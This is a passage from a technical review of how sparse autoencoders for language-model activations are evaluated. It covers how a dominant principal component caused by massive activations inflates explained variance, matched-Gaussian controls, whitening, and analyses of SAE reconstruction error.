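| Matched Gaussian, test B | No | Yes | Only their effect on mean and covariance | Yes, from noise |
| Fully randomised or step-0 transformer | Yes | No | No | Yes, from the random network |
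| Randomised except embeddings | Yes | No | Embeddings and unembeddings only | Yes, from the random network |
| Trained transformer with noise input | No | No | All except input embeddings | Yes, from the altered activations |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but they follow the covariance |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, within 37 degrees of the start |
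| Frozen encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but encoder directions are random |

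## When one direction holds most of the variance

The matched Gaussian has the same covariance as the activations, and in many language models one direction holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured a middle layer in each of ten models and found that the first principal component (PC1) holds between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can then reach an explained variance close to 1 by reconstructing that direction alone, even if it reconstructs the thousands of others badly.

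### Massive activations

The cause is a few enormous values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues called massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). "Activation" here means one entry of the vector, not the whole vector. By their rough definition, a massive activation exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations occurred in only two of the vector's entries, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

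These massive values hardly depend on the text. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 passages, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages left it unchanged, so the model apparently uses them as constants.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks write the massive values, which persist because each later block only adds its output to the activation. A block near the end of the network cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the block that writes the massive values, all the affected entries respond to nearly the same input direction, so they rise together in almost fixed ratios. The outlier tokens' activations therefore point in nearly the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise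 finds that the first token's direction is almost the same for every input once the massive values have appeared.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 100 lies at a distance A from the rest along some direction, and the variance in all other directions totals r². The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × A². If A = 100r, this is 99r², so the direction holds 99% of the total variance even though 99% of the tokens share the same position on it.

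In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for activations without the mean subtracted. They also test the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token. That token's activation then stayed within twice the length of other tokens' activations, and the activations no longer collapsed towards a single direction.

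Training produces the dominant direction. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance rises from 5% at the embedding to 93% after layer 3, whereas in untrained copies it stays at about 4% to 5%. If an SAE has the same EV on a trained and an untrained transformer, it may therefore reconstruct the trained one much worse outside PC1.

### Splitting the unexplained variance

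Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The reconstruction error x − x̂ has one part along PC1 and another at right angles to it, so their squared lengths add up to the total squared error. Dividing by the total variance V gives

FVU_total = E‖error along PC1‖² / V + E‖error outside PC1‖² / V

The variance along PC1 is w₁V and the variance outside it is (1 − w₁)V. Writing each term as a fraction of its own variance gives

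FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

where "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside PC1. In their SAEs, less than 0.3% of the error lies along PC1. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

The total therefore understates the content error by a factor that depends only on the activations.

To measure this, they trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and four latents per dimension on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. For most models, they trained five SAEs, each with a different seed that also set the order of the data. The table gives scores on held-out text for nine of the ten models.

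| Model | PC1 share | EV | EV outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1 ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.670 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.859 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.745 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.991 | 0.774 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.716 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.990 | 0.851 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.980 | 0.887 | 5.5 |
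| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.792 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 0.783 | 3.3 |

Qwen has the highest overall EV but the lowest EV outside PC1. Its PC1 share is 99.888%, so the remaining directions hold 0.112% of the variance. The SAE leaves 33.0% of that unexplained, which is 0.037% of the total, and the reported EV is 99.96%. An SAE that reproduced PC1 perfectly and predicted the mean for everything else would score 99.89%. Everything the Qwen SAE learned about the other 3,583 dimensions therefore raised its EV by less than 0.1 percentage points.

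EV also depends on the length of the test passages, because first tokens make up a larger share of short passages. Delisle and Tan scored one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. Its EV fell from 0.976 on 128-token passages to 0.881 on 2,049-token passages, although its EV outside PC1 rose slightly, from 0.806 to 0.822.

An SAE can even have a fairly high EV overall and fail completely outside PC1. Qwen Scope, a set of released SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extremely long activations from training. When Delisle and Tan included those activations in the test, one SAE had an EV of 0.85 overall but −14.7 outside PC1. On the 99% of tokens that remained after filtering, its EV was 0.723 overall and 0.717 outside PC1.

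The problem is much smaller for SAEs that take normalised activations as input. For one of the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, the ratio in the table's last column is 10.9 in the original space but only 1.03 in the normalised one.

### Several latents for one direction

Delisle and Tan rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained with a different seed, at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match. The pattern was similar in Qwen and the three larger Pythia models, but not in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant.

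The unmatched latents mostly combine to reconstruct PC1. Suppose PC1 is the first axis in three dimensions and an activation lies at (6, 0, 0). One SAE has the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). If both latents have the value 5, their contributions are (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0), which sum to (6, 0, 0). Another SAE can produce the same sum with the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but each direction in one has a cosine of only 0.36 with each direction in the other.

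The example also suggests why these latents seem so important. Setting one of them to zero leaves (3, −4, 0), with a squared error of 25, of which 16 lies outside PC1, where the original activation was zero. The loss may therefore rise because contributions outside PC1 no longer cancel, not because the model has lost a concept. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each important latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss.

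Each model had between 38 and 106 latents that shared PC1 in this way, about 1% of its live latents. At most 2.6% of these latents had a match in another run. On outlier tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for other directions.

One or two latents could do the same. Gao and colleagues found that their GPT-2 SAEs always learn a latent for the first token and another pointing the opposite way. The first latent's value on that token is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports many such opposed pairs among latents that fire often, including some that reconstruct PC1.

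TopK does not favour the simpler solution, because it limits how many latents fire but not how large their activations are. In the example, the two latents' activations sum to 10, whereas a single latent along PC1 would need only 6, so an L1 penalty would favour the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the proportion of important latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, but total FVU stayed at 0.0048, so EV did not reflect the change.

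With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred between runs. So the penalty made the split of PC1 across latents reproducible, but it did not concentrate PC1 in a single latent as the example suggests it would.

### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan address this by subtracting the mean and the PC1 component from each activation and training the SAE on what is left. They then add both back to the SAE's output, so the language model still receives the massive values it depends on.

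In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115.

Part of the improvement comes from using an extra number, because the PC1 coefficient is added to the 64 latents. With k reduced to 63, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept 68% to 80%. Agreement between whole dictionaries barely changed in most models, so the remedy does not solve the general problem that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different dictionaries.

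Passing PC1 through without error doesn't correct the reported EV either. Qwen's total EV rises to 0.9998, and only the score outside PC1 shows that 22% of the content variance is still missing. For an existing SAE, one can compute that score without retraining and leave latents aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. That exclusion alone gave matches for 77.5% to 96% of the top 50.

### Comparison with 64 principal components

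PCA is a more useful baseline once PC1 is set aside. Delisle and Tan tried two versions, both with 64 components outside PC1. One keeps the same 64 for every token, and the other picks the 64 with the largest squared values for each token. The table gives the FVU outside PC1.

| Model | Same 64 components | 64 chosen per token | Standard SAE | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
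| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.204 |

The SAEs clearly do better, so their high scores are not all due to PC1. Choosing components per token helps, but the learned dictionary helps more. This still doesn't show that the content is sparse. With 64 of 3,072 latents active, the standard SAE reaches an EV of 0.86, which is above the limit of 0.70 that Fletcher and colleagues' bound sets for isotropic noise in GPT-2's other 767 dimensions. But the content is far from isotropic, because 64 fixed components explain 46% of its variance and would explain only 8% if all directions had equal variance. An SAE could score well above 0.70 on a Gaussian with the same covariance as the content.

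### What a matched Gaussian would do

Delisle and Tan did not run a Gaussian control, so what follows is inference from their measurements.

In test B, where a new SAE trains on the Gaussian, the noise has the same PC1 as the activations, and two latents, one for each sign, can reconstruct that component. The Gaussian matched to Qwen should therefore score at least about 0.999, which would show that the real score of 0.9996 is not evidence of features. The same reasoning applies to Pythia-70M, for which McCann gives no Gaussian score. If PC1's share of the variance at McCann's sites is near the 82% in the table, an SAE that reconstructs only the mean and PC1 would have an EV of about 0.82, close to the lower end of the 0.85 to 0.99 range for rotation.

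Test A could mislead in the opposite direction. In Delisle and Tan's sample of Llama-3.1-8B activations, 1.3% came from first tokens. PC1 held 96.6% of the variance with them and 2.9% without them. If all first tokens share one position on PC1 and all other tokens share another, the first tokens lie 8.8 standard deviations from the mean and the others 0.11 on the opposite side. As in the earlier example of one outlier token in 1,000, an SAE with no latent for the side away from the outliers could then score 0.99 on the real activations and only about 0.5 on the Gaussian.

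There is some indirect evidence that SAEs fail on PC1 values outside their training range. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 without outlier tokens. Its EV on ordinary tokens was 0.907, compared with 0.906 for the standard SAE, but its EV on all tokens was −2.5.

Outliers may also have contributed to the gap that Li found between DINOv2 and its matched Gaussian in test B. Delisle and Tan report that PC1 holds 96% of the variance across image patches at a middle layer of one DINOv2 model. Li used a later layer, which would need its own check for outlier patches.

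The simplest fix is to drop the outlier tokens before matching the Gaussian. Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama, but PC1 still holds 99.7% of the variance afterwards in Qwen and 92% in Pythia-1.4B. A cutoff on activation length is more general but also needs checking. Delisle and Tan's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B imply that PC1 still holds about 95% of the variance among activations no longer than ten times the median length.

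Another repair is to remove PC1 from both data sets. Since this is an affine map, removing PC1 from the Gaussian samples gives exactly the Gaussian matched to the activations without PC1. However, outlier tokens can also be unusual in other directions. In Qwen they made up 1.9% of tokens but accounted for about a quarter of the standard SAE's error outside PC1.

For such a model, it would be better to fit one Gaussian to the outlier tokens and another to the rest, draw from each in the original proportions, and report the scores for each group separately. The noise would then contain the same kind of outliers as the activations, so any remaining gap would have to come from structure within a group. But the outlier group is small. Five million tokens would include about 64,000 first tokens from Llama, or only 16 per dimension, which is few for estimating a covariance matrix.

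### Whitening

Whitening goes further and removes the covariance altogether. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of 1. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* applies this to Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAE works on the whitened activations, and a final step restores the original scale.

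| SAE type | EV, standard | EV, whitened | Probing accuracy, standard | Probing accuracy, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| TopK | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.809 |

Probing accuracy with a single latent rose by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, while explained variance fell by about 5%. Scores on a test of removing spurious correlations, such as the one between gender and profession, improved by 54% for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for TopK SAEs.

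The study suggests that whitening gives all directions equal importance, including some that may contain only noise, and that the SAE uses part of its capacity on those. This can only be a partial explanation, because the training loss is the error after restoring the original scale, which still gives more weight to high-variance directions. The equal treatment would have to come from the encoder and the sparsity constraint, which both operate on whitened data.

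A reconstruction with lower EV can preserve the model's performance better. When Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on Qwen, total FVU rose to 2.4 times its standard value, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39%. With the SAE's output in place of the activations, the model's loss was 2.465, compared with 2.505 for the standard SAE. On GPT-2, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by less than 2% and made the loss slightly worse. The benefit seems to depend on how much of the variance PC1 holds.

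Whitening would also simplify the Gaussian control, because the Gaussian matched to whitened activations is isotropic noise, for which a ceiling is already known. For Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, that ceiling is again about 0.70, measured before restoring the scale. A higher score on whitened activations would prove that they have structure beyond the mean and covariance, without the need to train an SAE on noise. Outlier tokens could contribute little to that score through PC1, which would hold only 1/768 of the variance. Both studies restore the scale before they compute EV, so neither reports this score.

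## What the unexplained variance contains

FVU measures the size of an SAE's error but not its source. The dictionary may lack some of the model's features, the activations may contain dense noise that a sparse code represents badly, or the encoder may compute poor latent values. The source matters even when EV is close to 1, since Delisle and Tan found that such an SAE can leave up to a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. One early study compared the error with random noise, but its conclusion turned out to depend on the kind of noise.

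### Errors that changed predictions more than noise did

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether the direction of an SAE's error affects GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gurnee replaced each activation with its reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the activation. Gurnee measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if they stay the same and grows as they change. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention head outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

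Shrinkage was not the cause, because giving an activation the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction had almost no effect. Errors building up across tokens were not the main cause either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. For individual tokens, Gurnee also compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions had an effect typical of the random points, but others had a far larger one.

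Gurnee called the errors pathological and suspected that SAEs were missing important parts of the model's representations. A commenter on the post suggested a more favourable explanation. If later layers read the activation along particular feature directions and filter out small disturbances, random noise will barely affect any one reading. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets their values slightly wrong will concentrate its error on a few readings and change the predictions more than random noise does. Gurnee replied that every reconstruction should then have an unusually large effect, but not all did.

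### Why isotropic points are a weak comparison

Gurnee also listed a simpler possibility, which is that the random points were a bad baseline because activations are not isotropic. For a small displacement e, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If the displacement is independent of the activation, the average effect is ½ tr(F E[eeᵀ]), with F averaged over activations. To this approximation, the average effect depends on the displacements only through E[eeᵀ], which is their covariance if they average to zero. Two kinds of noise with the same length but different covariances can therefore have very different effects.

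Gurnee gives the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest. An isotropic displacement has half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. An SAE's error lies mostly in the occupied ones, so it should have about twice the effect. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 could arise in GPT-2 if the errors lay in about 170 of its 768 dimensions, and the model was equally sensitive to each of these and ignored the others. Real sensitivity doesn't divide this cleanly between dimensions, but ratios like Gurnee's don't require abnormal errors.

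### The rerun with matched covariance

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already used random Gaussian vectors with the activations' mean and covariance. They found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output sooner than moving it towards one of these vectors. But each direction was the target minus the original activation, so part of every displacement only removed the original. Heimersheim later added a note saying that this had made him less confident in the result.

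Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this and repeated Gurnee's test. Their two new baselines, which they call mixtures, leave the original activation out of the direction:

- **Covariance-matched mixture:** the difference between two samples from the matched Gaussian.
- **Real mixture:** the difference between two real activations, neither of them the one under test.

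In both cases the mean cancels, and the difference has twice the covariance of the activations. Each displacement was then rescaled to the same length as the SAE's error.

The reconstructions still changed the predictions much more than isotropic noise did, which confirms Gurnee's measurement. But the mixtures usually came closer than isotropic noise to matching the reconstructions' effect. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched mixture, so the excess mostly disappeared there. Results at other layers varied considerably. Lee and Heimersheim chart these results but don't name the layers where a gap remains. In a forum version of the paper, Daniel Lee doesn't explain the variation but suggests that it could come from the baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of some layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later said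 that the effect disappeared under the new baseline, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

The new baseline also weakened the evidence that SAEs find directions the model uses. Earlier work had found that moving an activation along an SAE's decoder direction changes the output more than moving it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this against isotropic noise at layer 6, but against the covariance-matched mixture, the decoder directions had a larger or smaller effect depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

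At layer 6 the two mixtures had almost the same effect, as the approximation above predicts for displacements with equal covariance. However, the paper does not mention excluding first tokens from the covariance estimate. PC1 holds about 97% of the variance at a middle layer of GPT-2 when first tokens are included. If the estimate included them, most of the Gaussian displacements would lie almost along PC1, whereas a difference between two ordinary tokens would not.

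### What this precedent supports

The rerun is a good reason to match the mean and covariance before calling an SAE result surprising. Isotropic noise made effects of ordinary size look pathological, and it would also make a modest EV look impressive.

Lee and Heimersheim's experiment supports the matched Gaussian less directly as a test of reconstruction. They used the Gaussian to choose a displacement and measured the change in the model's predictions, but no SAE reconstructed a Gaussian sample. They also matched the covariance of the activations, not of the SAE's errors. The two can differ a lot, because an SAE captures high-variance directions best and leaves relatively more error in the others. A stricter control would draw noise with the same covariance as the SAE's errors. If the reconstruction still had a larger effect than this noise, the excess would have to come from how the error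 depends on the particular activation or from structure in the error beyond its covariance.

GPT-2 also responds differently to real activations and matched Gaussian samples. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) moved 1,000 activations towards one or the other. The final layer's activation changed fastest after an average distance of 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for Gaussian ones. Moving towards a target also removes the original activation, so this comparison has the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified. But a second experiment started from each type of activation and moved towards a random target, and the output changed more slowly around real activations than around Gaussian samples. Structure beyond the mean and covariance therefore affects the model's computation, whether or not it affects EV.

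### The constant term in scaling fits

If missing features caused all of the error, a larger dictionary should keep reducing it. Gao and colleagues found that the error curves flattened as SAE size or training compute increased, and that adding a constant term substantially improved their fits to these curves. This surprised them because an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct anything.

In Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, FVU approaches a constant of 0.267 × k^(−0.085) as the SAE gets wider. This limit is 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.16 at k = 512, so the fit implies a maximum EV of 0.80 and 0.84 respectively. A separate fit to training compute has a constant of 0.09. The two curves should approach the same limit for a given k, but no realistic k would lower the first constant to 0.09. The constants are therefore best treated as descriptions of the sizes tested, rather than as measurements of variance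 that would stay unexplained at any size.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured could be Gaussian noise. To check this, the paper reports training SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors with k = 32. The error fell roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. The table converts these exponents and adds the one implied by Fletcher and colleagues' bound for isotropic noise. For large dictionaries, that exponent is −2k/(n − k).

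| Data | Exponent | Reduction in error per doubling of latents | Increase in latents needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 activations | −0.26 | 16.5% | 14 times |
| Gaussian data, trained SAEs | −0.04 | 2.7% | 34 million times |
| Isotropic noise, theoretical bound | −0.087 | 5.9% | 2,900 times |

If a component of the unexplained variance scales like the Gaussian data, using 64 times as many latents would reduce it by only 15%. Such a component would look constant over the range of sizes researchers can train. The experiment therefore shows that dense noise could flatten the curve, but not that it did, since a long tail of rare features, each with little variance, could also flatten it.

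Gao and colleagues do not mention matching the Gaussian's covariance to that of GPT-2's activations. Uneven variance reduces the effective number of dimensions, and the bound for a Gaussian with all its variance spread equally over 278 dimensions also has an exponent of −0.26. The difference between the first two rows is therefore not yet evidence that GPT-2 activations have structure beyond their covariance. Training on the matched Gaussian at several dictionary sizes would show how much of the difference remains.

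### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (TMLR, 2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector itself, using publicly released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text, then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and scored the fits on the rest.

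A regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and another explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the whole error vector. The abstract summarises these results as predicting over 90% of the error's norm and about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Missing features could explain why the error's length is predictable. Suppose two perpendicular features are each off or on, with sizes 2 and 3 when on. Their sum can be (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), with squared lengths 0, 4, 9 and 13. The dot product of each sum with (2, 3) equals its squared length, so a linear function predicts the squared length perfectly. The squared length of an error made up of nearly perpendicular, rarely active features would be predictable in much the same way.

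Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts: features absent from the dictionary, a dense component of the activation, and error the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned. They expect the linearly predictable part of the error to contain mostly the first two and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error, to contain mostly the third. As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank, while nonlinear error stayed roughly the same fraction of the total variance in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers.

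They tested this account in several ways:

- **Known noise.** They used an SAE's outputs as artificial activations, so that the true features were known, and added Gaussian noise either before or after a second pass through the SAE. Their estimates of dense and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added.
- **New SAEs.** They trained one SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The FVUs were about 0.54 and 0.59, and the latents of the first were about 5 percentage points more interpretable.
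- **Effect on the model.** Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part is harmless.

The first test shows that the method can separate the two kinds of noise when the data fit the assumed model. The second shows a real but small difference. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained about 41% of that error, so the nonlinear part may still contain learnable structure.

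### Predictable error in data without features

Even for Gaussian data, some of the error can be linearly predicted from the activation. If the decoder is a least-squares fit to the latents, the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, so the covariance between the error and the activation equals the covariance of the error itself. A linear regression of the error on the activation therefore explains at least a fraction FVU of the error's variance, pooled over dimensions. The fraction explained is exactly FVU for isotropic noise with the same error in every direction.

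Uneven variance can raise the figure much further. If a Gaussian has variances 9 and 1, and an SAE reconstructs the first direction perfectly and omits the second, the FVU is 0.1. The error is then just the second coordinate, so the activation predicts all of it. Engels and colleagues checked that their regression was not just undoing a uniform shrinkage. That check doesn't rule out an SAE that reconstructs some directions less accurately than others, which is a sensible way to compress any data with uneven variance.

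This could also account for part of the constant nonlinear error. In the isotropic case, the nonlinear share of the total variance is FVU × (1 − FVU). If a wider dictionary lowers the FVU from 0.4 to 0.3, this share falls only from 0.24 to 0.21, even though the data has no fixed component.

The predictable length of the error is better evidence of structure. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so there is no reason to expect an SAE trained on it to make larger errors on one side than on the other. If its errors are equally large for opposite deviations, no linear function can predict their squared length. The 70% to 95% predictability that Engels and colleagues found would then be impossible on a matched Gaussian. Sparse features that are never negative could explain it, but so could clusters with different typical error sizes.

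### Missing features, dense noise or encoder failure

Encoder failure is the easiest to test, because one can keep the dictionary and search for better latent values. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term amortization gap for how much worse a fast encoder does than the best sparse code for each activation. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with a search at the same L0, total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and nonlinear error hardly changed. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refitting the latent values improved relative error by only 0.024.

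A small gain from searching may mean either that the encoder is good or that the dictionary is bad, because even a good search can't make up for wrong directions. In synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues, a similar search helped substantially when the dictionary was accurate but much less when it was not.

A weak encoder may also cause the bad dictionary, since the two train together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found on synthetic data that giving a trained SAE a better search did not close its gap to a method that used that search while learning its dictionary. The encoder's mistakes during training could therefore distort the decoder directions, which a later search can't correct. However, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that SAEs built on matching pursuit, which search during training, reconstructed Gemma 2 2B activations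 better than the standard ones tested but did worse at detecting labelled concepts.

Missing features almost certainly account for some of the error on real activations, because wider dictionaries reduce it and contain features that smaller ones lack. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides further evidence from SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their error was smaller and less linearly predictable than that of general-purpose SAEs for the same model, as expected if they had learned features that the others missed. However, a lower FVU also lowers the minimum predictability, so part of the drop in predictability would occur without any new features.

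The case for dense noise is the weakest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the dense component as a proposed explanation that researchers have not identified in trained models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that an SAE and a different sparse method tended to have large errors on the same tokens. This makes a fault in one encoder a less likely cause, but the paper suggests that the errors could come from very rare features as well as from dense or nonlinear components.

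An EV below 1 does not by itself show why some variance is unexplained, and in most SAEs there is probably more than one cause. The constant in a scaling fit and the linear predictability of the error vector do not identify the causes either, since both can arise in Gaussian data. Repeating both analyses on SAEs trained on a matched Gaussian, at the same dictionary sizes and L0, would show how much of each result the covariance explains.
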